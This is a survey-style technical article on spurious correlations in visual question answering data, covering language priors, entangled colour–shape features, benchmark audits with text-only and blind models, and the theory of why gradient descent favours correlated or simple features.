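# Spurious correlations in visual question answering data and the entangled features they produce

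## What an entangled feature is, and how visual question answering works

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. VQA systems are neural networks that learn from large collections of worked examples, and these collections contain regularities that are not part of the task. For example, bananas in photographs are mostly yellow, and one artificial set of training scenes was deliberately built without cyan cubes. Such regularities are spurious correlations, meaning that they hold in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Colour and shape are separate attributes, which are properties of an object or scene that can vary independently. But a network that was trained only on certain colours with certain shapes may learn an entangled feature, an internal feature that mixes the two. The network still answers correctly while the correlation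 holds, so an ordinary test does not reveal the fault.

### The task and its data

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) sets out the free-form version of the task. Each item has an image, a question that a person wrote about it ("How many slices of pizza are there?") and answers from ten other people. If $n$ of the ten gave the same answer as the system, the system scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, so three matching answers earn full marks. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers are a single word. This makes scoring easy to automate, but a one-word answer doesn't show how a system arrived at it.

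Research on the problem often uses four datasets. VQA v1, which Agrawal and colleagues released with their paper, has 614,163 questions on 204,721 photographs and another 150,000 on clip-art scenes. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA v2, which has about 1.1 million image-question pairs and pairs most questions with two similar photographs that have different answers. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) and *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) each introduced a dataset of the same name. For GQA, Hudson and Manning used a program to generate 22 million questions from annotated descriptions of 113,000 photographs, then cut them down to a balanced set of 1.7 million. CLEVR has 100,000 computer-rendered scenes instead of photographs, and about a million generated questions. Each scene has three to ten objects, each a cube, sphere or cylinder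 in one of eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Because a program placed every object, experimenters know every attribute exactly and can decide which attributes appear together.

Researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test splits. The network adjusts its internal weights on the first, its designers choose settings on the second, and they keep the third aside for the final score. In CLEVR the splits hold 70,000, 15,000 and 15,000 images. A separate test split catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but because all three splits normally come from the same source, it does not catch one that relies on a regularity running through the whole collection. If no cube in the collection is cyan, for example, no test cube is cyan either, and confusing colour with shape does not lower the network's score. To expose the confusion, researchers need conflicting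 items, in which the correlation is broken, or a whole body of shifted data, whose correlations differ from those of the training set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers test such systems, describes VQA and GQA as resting on fixed, public splits, and controlled constructions like CLEVR as stress tests for shortcuts.

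### Two places for a correlation to sit

In VQA a spurious correlation can link the question to the answer, or it can link two attributes inside the images.

The link between question and answer produces a language prior, a tendency to give the answer that the wording makes likely, whatever the image shows. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of "What color is the banana?", to which a system can reply "yellow" without looking. Goyal and colleagues point out that balancing the answers across a dataset does not remove the problem. A network exploits the probability of an answer given the question, $P(A \mid Q)$, which can stay uneven even when the overall distribution $P(A)$ is even. They therefore use pairs of photographs that give the same question different answers, so a system that relies only on the wording must get at least one wrong.

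Correlations within images arise when objects and attributes often appear together, either in the world or because of how the dataset was made. Hudson and Manning note that most tomatoes are red and most tables wooden. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, use the example of a training set in which spheres are often yellow. In their causal graph, a bias in how the dataset was made is a common cause of "yellow" and "sphere", and neither attribute influences the other. Standard training minimises the average error on the training examples, so it still rewards a network for using one attribute to guess the other.

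Language priors and correlations between attributes overlap, so an experimenter has to take care to separate them. The question "What colour is the cube?" names a shape, so if cubes come in only four colours, a system can narrow down the answer without seeing the image. The question "What colour is the thing to the left of the sphere?" does not name the object's shape, so a cube's usual colours can influence the answer only through the image. A system trained on questions alone will therefore reveal a language prior but can miss a correlation between attributes. To counter the language prior, Goyal and colleagues asked crowd workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. The workers tended to fail when exceptions were rare, as with bananas that are not yellow, so this remedy falls short where attributes are most strongly correlated.

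### From image to answer

The older kind of VQA system has two channels that meet near the end. In the best-performing system of Agrawal and colleagues, an image-recognition network turns the picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a second network, which reads the question word by word, turns it into a vector of 2,048. Two further layers bring both down to 1,024 numbers, and the system multiplies the vectors entry by entry:

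$$z = \tilde v \odot \tilde q,$$

where $\tilde v$ comes from the image and $\tilde q$ from the question. A small classifier then turns $z$ into a probability for each of the 1,000 commonest answers in the training data. Those 1,000 cover about 83% of the answers people gave, and the system cannot produce any other. Later designs changed the point of contact. Some of the systems that Johnson and colleagues tested join the two vectors end to end, and one uses attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the image regions relevant to the question.

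Current multimodal language models generate an answer piece by piece instead of choosing one from a fixed list. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) describes their three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model. The encoder cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $p$ and produces one vector, called a vision token, for each patch, which gives $HW/p^2$ tokens. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with patches of side 14 yields 576. The connector, often a small network, converts each token into the format in which the language model receives words. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes how the model then takes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token at each step of the answer.

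A correlation may enter such a model at several points. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the common recipe, which starts with a separately pretrained vision encoder and language model and then trains on captioned images. Each stage has its own data and regularities, so if colour depends on shape somewhere inside the finished model, that dependence may not come from VQA examples at all. Du and colleagues say these models are remarkably capable across multimodal tasks but still have difficulty with new combinations of familiar attributes.

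In both kinds of system, the readout is the last stage, which turns internal features into an answer. In the older systems, it is the classifier on top of $z$. In a multimodal language model, where the readout begins depends on the layer under study. It always includes the final matrix that scores the next token, and for someone examining the vision encoder, it includes the whole language model.

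### Features, probes and the cube detector

While a network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers. This list, the layer's activity, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, defines a feature as a geometric structure in that space, tied to some concept, that predicts the presence of the concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour associated with it. The simplest such structure is a direction. If $h(x)$ is the activity for image $x$ and $\phi$ is a direction, the number $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation. It works for many concepts but has well-documented exceptions.

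The arrangement a designer would want is a linearly factored representation, in which each attribute adds its own vector, whatever the other attributes are. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, give the formal definition, which for two attributes comes to

$$h(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}.$$

Suppose a direction $\phi$ is used to detect cubes. An object's score is $\phi^\top u_{\text{colour}} + \phi^\top u_{\text{shape}}$, which depends on shape alone only if the colour term is the same for every colour. In an invented example, being a cube adds 0.6, being grey adds 0.4, being a cylinder or cyan adds nothing, and the detector fires above 0.8. A grey cube scores 1.0 and a cyan cylinder scores 0, so the detector makes no mistakes on training data that contains only those two kinds of object.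 But a cyan cube scores 0.6, so the detector misses it. The feature is entangled because its value also depends on colour, even though it is meant to represent shape.

In this example, only the direction is wrong. The representation is still factored, so another direction would pick out cubes of any colour, as long as the difference between a cube and a cylinder does not coincide with a difference between colours. If the vector for "cube" changed with the colour, there might be no direction that worked for every colour.

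An entangled feature is easy to confuse with a polysemantic neuron, which is a single entry in the list of activations that responds to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active both for images of cats and for images of cars. This can happen even if cats and cars don't appear together in the training data. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough dimensions for its features. Unlike the cat-and-car neuron, which fires for either concept, the cube detector fires, roughly speaking, only for both attributes together, because they occurred together in the training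 data. It may also be spread over many neurons, none of which stands out when examined alone.

To find out what the network's internal activity contains, researchers keep the network fixed and train a probe, a small classifier, to recover an attribute from that activity. The probe's accuracy on new images is the attribute's decodability. The probe needs balanced training data, because a probe for shape trained only on grey cubes and cyan cylinders can score perfectly by using colour. Its accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could recover colour, shape and texture at well above chance from untrained networks. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose an attribute beforehand, but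 they then have to work out what each feature represents.

### Three conditions behind one wrong answer

Suppose every cyan object in training was a cylinder. Someone shows the network a cyan cube and asks, "What shape is the object on the left?" It answers "cylinder". At least three internal conditions could cause that answer, and experiments outside VQA have produced a version of each.

A network may encode colour and shape together in one mixed feature. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height, which a network could combine into a single factor for size. They trained networks to compress images into a few numbers, using scenes in which an object's size was correlated with the viewing angle. Among 180 networks trained on strongly correlated scenes, even the one that best separated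 the attributes by a standard measure had two internal numbers that each encoded a mixture of size and angle. One tracked variation along the main line of the correlation, and the other tracked smaller deviations at right angles to it. Together, the two numbers may still contain enough information to distinguish size from angle, although neither does alone.

Shape may instead be a suppressed attribute, meaning that training has made it harder to recover. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on objects whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could recover colour almost perfectly, but shape much less accurately. In some layers of one network, the probe recovered shape less accurately than before training.

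Both attributes may instead be present and usable, with the fault in the last stage, a misreading readout that relies on the wrong one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks that sort waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, only 240 of 4,795 images show a waterbird against land or a landbird against water, and the networks relied heavily on the background. When the background was replaced with plain grey, the same networks recognised the birds almost as well as networks trained without the correlation.

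These conditions are matters of degree, and one network may have more than one of them, perhaps at different layers. They also need different repairs. Retraining the readout can fix a readout that uses the features wrongly, and it may help with mixed features if the attributes can still be distinguished using several features together. It cannot recover information that the features have lost.

Different kinds of evidence can tell different ones of these conditions apart. A wrong answer to a conflicting item is compatible with all of them. A probe for shape, trained on balanced data, narrows the possibilities. If it fails at a layer where a probe of the untrained network succeeded, shape has been suppressed there. If it succeeds, shape is available and the readout is the more likely cause of the error, although the probe may have recovered shape by combining several mixed features. A successful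 probe shows only that the information is present. Interventions test whether the network uses it by altering the image or the network's activity and recording whether the answer changes. Retraining only the readout tests directly whether the existing features were good enough. An audit of the training data doesn't examine the network, so it can establish only that the correlation was there to be learned.

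## Audits of benchmark data

The simplest audit of a VQA dataset is to group the questions by their opening words and count the answers in each group. In VQA v1, Agrawal and colleagues found that 38% of the questions about photographs had yes-or-no answers, and 59% of those answers were "yes". Of the numerical answers, 26% were "2". Narrower question types are more skewed. According to Goyal and colleagues, the right answer is "tennis" for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is" and "yes" for 98% of those that begin "Is there a clock". A system that always answers "yes" scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a".

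Some of this skew reflects the world, and some comes from the way people wrote the questions. The workers could see the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. Someone who doesn't know this and relies on common sense has little reason to expect so many "yes" answers. In a test by Agrawal and colleagues, people who answered "Is there" questions without the image scored 72%. A network trained on the questions alone scored 86.5%, presumably because it had learned the question writers' habit.

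### Mutual information

To compare many pairs of attributes, an auditor needs a single number for how strongly two of them depend on each other. The standard choice is mutual information. For attributes $X$ and $Y$, such as colour and shape, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the share of objects that have both values, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares that have each one. If the attributes are independent, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y)$ for every pair and the sum is zero. The same quantity equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. In other words, it is the amount of uncertainty about shape that disappears once the colour is known.

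In a hypothetical dataset, 40% of the objects are red cubes, 40% are blue cylinders, 10% are red cylinders and 10% are blue cubes. The mutual information between colour and shape is about 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if every cube were red and every cylinder blue.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when a combination is missing altogether. If a dataset has eight colours and three shapes in equal numbers of every combination, except that it has no cyan cubes, the mutual information is only about 0.05 bits out of a possible 1.58. Auditors therefore also need to count each combination. In small samples, chance alone makes the estimate come out above zero, even when the attributes are unrelated. Shuffling one attribute among the objects and recalculating shows how large this effect is.

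The calculation needs the attributes of every object. CLEVR provides them, as does its variant with a deliberate correlation between colour and shape, but people have to annotate them for photographs.

Mutual information can also be calculated between questions and answers, and Goyal and colleagues' argument for balancing answers question by question amounts to raising $H(A \mid Q)$. The mutual information is hard to calculate by counting because most questions occur only once. In CLEVR, 853,554 of the 999,968 questions are unique. A practical substitute is to train a network to predict the answer from the question alone. If its average prediction loss on new questions is $L$ bits, the mutual information is at least $H(A) - L$. This is a lower bound on how much the wording reveals about the answer, because a better network may have a lower loss.

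### Rules over words, image regions and answers

Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2019), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, searched VQA v2 for combinations of words, image content and answers. They used rule mining, which finds items that often occur together in a database. Each question becomes a record containing its words, an answer and a "visual word" for one region of the image. To define the visual words, they cut 300,000 patches from photographs and grouped them by similarity into 1,250 clusters. Some clusters correspond to objects such as zebras, and others to scenes such as people eating.

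The algorithm then lists rules of the form $A \rightarrow C$, meaning that records containing the items $A$ tend to have the answer $C$. A rule's support is the share of all records that contain both $A$ and $C$. Its confidence is the share of the records containing $A$ that also contain $C$:

$$\text{confidence}(A \rightarrow C) = \frac{n(A \text{ and } C)}{n(A)}.$$

Manjunatha and colleagues generally kept rules with a confidence above 0.2. One rule links "why" and "helmet" to the answer "safety" with a confidence of 0.77, and another links "why" and "blurry" to "movement" with a confidence of 0.46. Neither rule includes a visual word, which suggests that the question's wording was enough to predict the answer. For questions about what a man is doing, the rules lead to surfing, skateboarding, snowboarding and playing Wii. For a woman, the only rule they list leads to "texting".

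Manjunatha and colleagues suspect that the photographs themselves are skewed by gender. But the "texting" rule has a support of 1.9 in 100,000, or about four of the roughly 214,000 validation questions. Rule mining can suggest what to look for, but a rule based on so few cases is weak evidence about a dataset.

The study's rules describe a trained network as well as the dataset, because the network produced the recorded answers and the image regions were those to which its attention gave most weight. Running the same procedure on human answers and annotated objects would remove the network from the result. A more important weakness for correlations between colour and shape is that the image-recognition network behind the visual words is partly insensitive to colour, so Manjunatha and colleagues had difficulty finding rules that involve colour.

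### Text-only models on VQA v1 and v2

A text-only network can use the whole question, so it finds patterns that counting answers by the question's opening words misses. On VQA v1, always answering "yes" scored 29.7%, and giving the most common answer for each question type scored 37.5%. Agrawal and colleagues' best question-only network reached 50.4%. Adding the image raised that to 57.8%, only about seven points more. People improved far more, from 41% with the question alone to 83% with both, so the questions did need the image, and the network was getting much of its score without it.

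To make the pairs in VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues offered workers 24 candidate photographs for each question. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, or about 135,000. For about 9% of questions, answers from ten other people showed that the new photograph had the same answer as the original. Even so, the entropy of the answers within a question type rose by 56% on average. "Tennis" and "baseball" were still the most common sports answers, but by a smaller margin.

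Balancing the data lowered the accuracy of text-only networks less than one might expect. Goyal and colleagues found that such a network scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the original data, and 43.0% when trained and tested on the balanced data. Always answering "yes" scored 24.0% on the balanced data, so using the wording of the questions still added 19 points.

Pairing each question with two photographs that have different answers reduces what a system can infer from the wording, but doesn't eliminate it. If one photograph shows tennis and the other baseball, a system that always answers "tennis" is still right half the time. The wording still narrows hundreds of possible answers to a few. Unpaired questions also keep their original skew. VQA-CP, a later version of the data, instead makes the common answers in training differ from those in the test.

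### CLEVR's rejection sampling and what it left behind

Johnson and colleagues had more control over CLEVR because a program wrote its questions. The questions belong to 90 families, each with templates such as "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" The program fills in a template, works out the answer from its record of the scene, and discards some questions (rejection sampling) so that the answers within each family are roughly even. The objects' attributes are also random, so in the standard version colour has no built-in connection with shape.

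The method worked for questions about a single attribute. A text-only LSTM, a network that reads the question word by word, scored close to the chance rates of 12.5% for the eight colours and 33.3% for the three shapes. But it scored about 60% on questions about whether something exists, where chance is 50%, and 42% on counting questions, where always giving the most common count scored 35%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of an existence question predicts its answer. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so a question with more conditions is more likely to have the answer "no". Sampling within a family doesn't prevent this, because questions in the same family can have different numbers of conditions. On counting questions, high counts are rare because a scene has at most ten objects and the questions ask about only some of them, so the sampler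 could only bring the answers closer to an even spread.

Because every CLEVR question is also a program, Johnson and colleagues could look for shortcuts that involve the image. They removed steps from each program and checked whether the answer changed. For example, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" normally requires finding the cylinder first, but if all the cubes in a scene are brown, a system can skip that step and still answer correctly. They also replaced relations such as "in front of the sphere" with positions such as "in the front half of the image", and identified questions whose answers stayed the same. A text-only model cannot detect either shortcut, since both depend on what the image contains. Checking photographs this way would require a complete record of the objects in each one.

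### Training on the test set

Many recent benchmarks have only a test set, so a text-only network has no training split from which to learn the regularities. Researchers usually run a blind test instead, in which a ready-made multimodal model answers the questions without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this misses whatever a model could learn from the test set's own patterns. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question gets a bias score from a model that never trained on it. The average bias score estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved without images.

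Brown and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, before and after this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's estimate is to the right answer.

| Benchmark | Content | Before training | After training | Gain |
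|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Questions such as which object is closer | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions selected to need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Questions that need expert knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains both use question templates, and simple counts explain part of the gains. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, but training added 13.6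 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions barely helped, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing an image. Brown and colleagues conclude that this success comes mostly from knowledge the model already had. Rebalancing the answers to repair a test set can remove a pattern in it but doesn't affect a model's general knowledge.

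Brown and colleagues then used hand-written filters to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. For one video model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing about 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the full audit on the reduced set, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns.

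### Current models without the image

Audits with newer models find that many questions in widely used benchmarks can be answered from the text alone. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and collected eight answers per question from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. They discarded questions that the models usually got right, with cutoffs of 80% accuracy for yes-or-no questions and 50% for the rest. This removed 40.7% of the questions.

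*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks from text alone. On VideoMME, where random choice scores 25%, GPT-5 scored 48.2% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. On MMVU, which tests expert knowledge, they scored 57.1% and 63.4%, against 19.8% for random choice. Sometimes the wording of a question reveals the answer. For example, a model can choose "more colorful" when asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it. In other cases the model relies on general knowledge, rules out absurd options or assumes a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself. The same problem affects training data, as GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set, without any visual input.

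The 40–60% range overstates how many questions can be answered from the text, because it includes correct guesses. If GPT-5 could answer some of the VideoMME questions without guessing and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, a score of 48.2% would mean that it answered about 31% without guessing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure would be about 44%. Zhang and colleagues found that the order of the options made little difference to Gemini's answers, but a model can give the same answer in any order and still be right by chance.

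*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proposes a correction for comparisons between blind and ordinary scores:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from chance. For a model with three billion parameters, the uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The two benchmarks had looked alike, but the model needed the image far more on BLINK.

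In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This ratio is also not corrected for chance, so part of it comes from guessing. Chance cannot explain the result of another experiment, in which they trained a text-only model of three billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

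Asadi and colleagues also found that the instructions affect the result of a blind test. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Without that notice, models often described an image that wasn't there and reasoned from the description. An auditor who asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from text.

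Blind scores also depend on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video on all three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Even if a benchmark's designers removed every question that the models of the day could answer blind, it may need another audit a year later. Designers can still write questions that are hard to guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model without images passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly by luck on questions with two possible answers.

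### Visual knowledge from text

Models learn some of what images are likely to contain from text, before they are trained on any images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, call this knowledge a visual prior. They trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, connected them to a vision encoder and tested them on 16 visual benchmarks. Performance on visual questions improved as they increased the share of text involving reasoning, such as code and mathematics, up to about 75%. Text describing the visual world also helped, but a small amount was enough. Such text is common on ordinary web pages. When they used a language model to label passages from these pages, it marked 14% as describing visual attributes such as colour, size and shape.

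In one experiment, Han and colleagues began visual training by withholding the images, so the model learned to answer visual questions from text, and then trained it with the images as usual. For their better model, the average score rose from 38.6% to 39.6%. The score rose from 29.0% to 31.3% on benchmarks that depend on knowledge, but fell from 23.6% to 22.6% on reading text and charts. Part of the benefit may come from learning the task's format early. The pattern also fits their suggestion that training without images strengthened the model's use of its existing knowledge, which helps less when the answer is printed in the image.

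A multimodal model can therefore associate bananas with yellow even if its VQA data is perfectly balanced, because people write about yellow bananas. An audit of the benchmark would not detect this association. Han and colleagues tested abilities rather than biased associations, so their results make it plausible that a model learns correlations between attributes from text, but don't show how strong any particular correlation is.

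### From an available shortcut to a used one

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is present, and either route can produce the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer given with the image present does not reveal whether the model relied on the text. The study therefore compares the model's responses with and without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy for reliance on the text.

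Models differ in how far they exploit the same shortcuts. When Brown and colleagues tested seven models on the reduced version of VSI-Bench, the gap between scores with and without vision widened most for the two that had scored highest without vision on the original benchmark, and hardly changed for those that had scored lowest. All seven had faced the same questions, so the audit of the questions could not have predicted which models would depend on the patterns in them.

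Blind tests can also miss correlations inside the images, such as an absence of cyan cubes. Counting how often each colour appears with each shape would reveal that gap, but not which internal fault, if any, a network trained on those images had developed.

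## Theory of learning from correlated attributes

A network trained on images without cyan cubes could learn to recognise shape and ignore colour, but with ordinary training it tends to learn a mixture of the two. A linear model with two weights is enough to show why.

### A linear example with two attributes

Let $s$ be an object's shape, with $s = 1$ for a cube and $s = -1$ for a cylinder, and let $c$ be its colour, with $c = 1$ for grey and $c = -1$ for cyan. The model receives the input $x = (s, 3c)$, so colour changes the input three times as much as shape does. Colour might also have the larger effect in an image, because it affects every pixel of an object, while shape mainly affects the outline. The model's output is $\hat y = w_1 s + 3 w_2 c$, and the correct answer is $s$. The error is half the mean squared difference between $\hat y$ and $s$. Training starts with both weights at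 zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Suppose that colour always matches shape in training. Every input is then $(1, 3)$ or $(-1, -3)$, so every adjustment is a multiple of $(1, 3)$, and the weights always have the form $\alpha(1, 3)$. The output on a training example is $10\alpha s$, which is correct when $\alpha = 0.1$. Training ends at the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$, and the model computes

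$$\hat y = 0.1\,s + 0.9\,c.$$

The model makes no errors on the training data. For a cyan cube, its output is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so it classifies the cube as a cylinder.

Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fit the training data equally well, including $(1, 0)$, which uses shape alone. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.1 for the mixture and 1 for shape alone. If the input were $(s, kc)$ for another scale $k$, the model would compute $(s + k^2 c)/(1 + k^2)$. With $k = 1$, the two attributes would get equal weight and the output for a cyan cube would be zero. The perfect correlation causes the mixing, and the difference in scale determines which attribute dominates.

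A few conflicting examples change the best solution but not the early course of training. Let the correlation between $s$ and $c$ be 0.9, which means that colour matches shape for 95% of the objects. The weights $(1, 0)$ are now the only ones with the lowest error. How fast the model reaches them depends on the covariance matrix of the input,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.7 \\ 2.7 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

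Its eigenvectors are the directions in which learning proceeds independently, and its eigenvalues, about 9.83 and 0.17, give the speeds. The fast direction, roughly $(0.29, 0.96)$, increases the weights of both attributes together. The slow direction, roughly $(0.96, -0.29)$, transfers weight from colour to shape, and the model learns it about 56 times more slowly.

With a step size of 0.1, one step covers 98% of the distance to the solution in the fast direction and 1.7% in the slow one. Early in training, the model therefore computes roughly $0.09s + 0.84c$, which classifies 95% of the training examples correctly but misclassifies every conflicting one. The output for a cyan cube becomes positive only after about 32 steps, and the model needs about 260 steps to cover 99% of the distance in the slow direction.

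This calculation applies both inside a network and at its output. If $x$ is the input to an internal unit, that unit becomes an entangled feature. If $x$ is the last internal layer, the features already separate shape and colour, and the two weights form a misreading readout.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer, and not on squared error. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the preference for directions with large eigenvalues remains. They consider a linear classifier with two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Gradient descent then approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest squared weights that keep every example at least a set distance from the boundary. After rescaling the data so that every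 direction has a variance of one, the quantity it minimises is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the direction's original eigenvalue. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, a given amount of weight on the slow direction costs 56 times as much as on the fast one.

A model with only two weights eventually has to use shape to fit the conflicting examples, but a model with many more inputs can memorise them instead. In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues used 1,000 examples with one reliable feature, one spurious feature on five times the scale, and a varying number of noise inputs. The spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. With enough noise inputs, the classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with noise. Whitening the data, which makes all the eigenvalues equal, greatly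 reduced reliance on the spurious feature. According to their formula for large datasets with more noise inputs than examples, the weights for these settings should approach 0.97 on the reliable feature and 0.004 on the spurious one.

Whitening cannot help when shape and colour are perfectly correlated. The direction that separates them then has an eigenvalue of zero, so the data has no variation along that direction to rescale.

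### Simplicity bias

In a nonlinear network, colour can also dominate because it is easier to compute than shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If one class occupies the middle of the feature's range and the other occupies both ends, the boundary needs two.

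They proved a theorem about data with one simple feature and one complex feature, both perfectly predictive, among many coordinates of random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Training adjusts only the hidden layer's weights, starting from small random values, and uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples already classified correctly by a set margin. With enough examples, a fixed number of training steps brings the test error close to zero. By then the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the complex one by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic terms, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The weights on the complex feature have barely changed.

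Shah and colleagues found the same preference in larger networks. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their answers. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

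The preference for a simple feature can persist even when it is less reliable than the complex ones. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data.

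This is difficult to apply to VQA because nobody has counted the pieces in a boundary between cubes and cylinders in images. Colour is plausibly simpler than shape, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations were limited to partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

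LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network that is still small but trained in a more usual way, with both layers changing and a logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). The correct answer depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the answer in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The paper proves that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the answer and 0% on the rest. The training data would be enough for the network to learn the correct rule without the shortcut.

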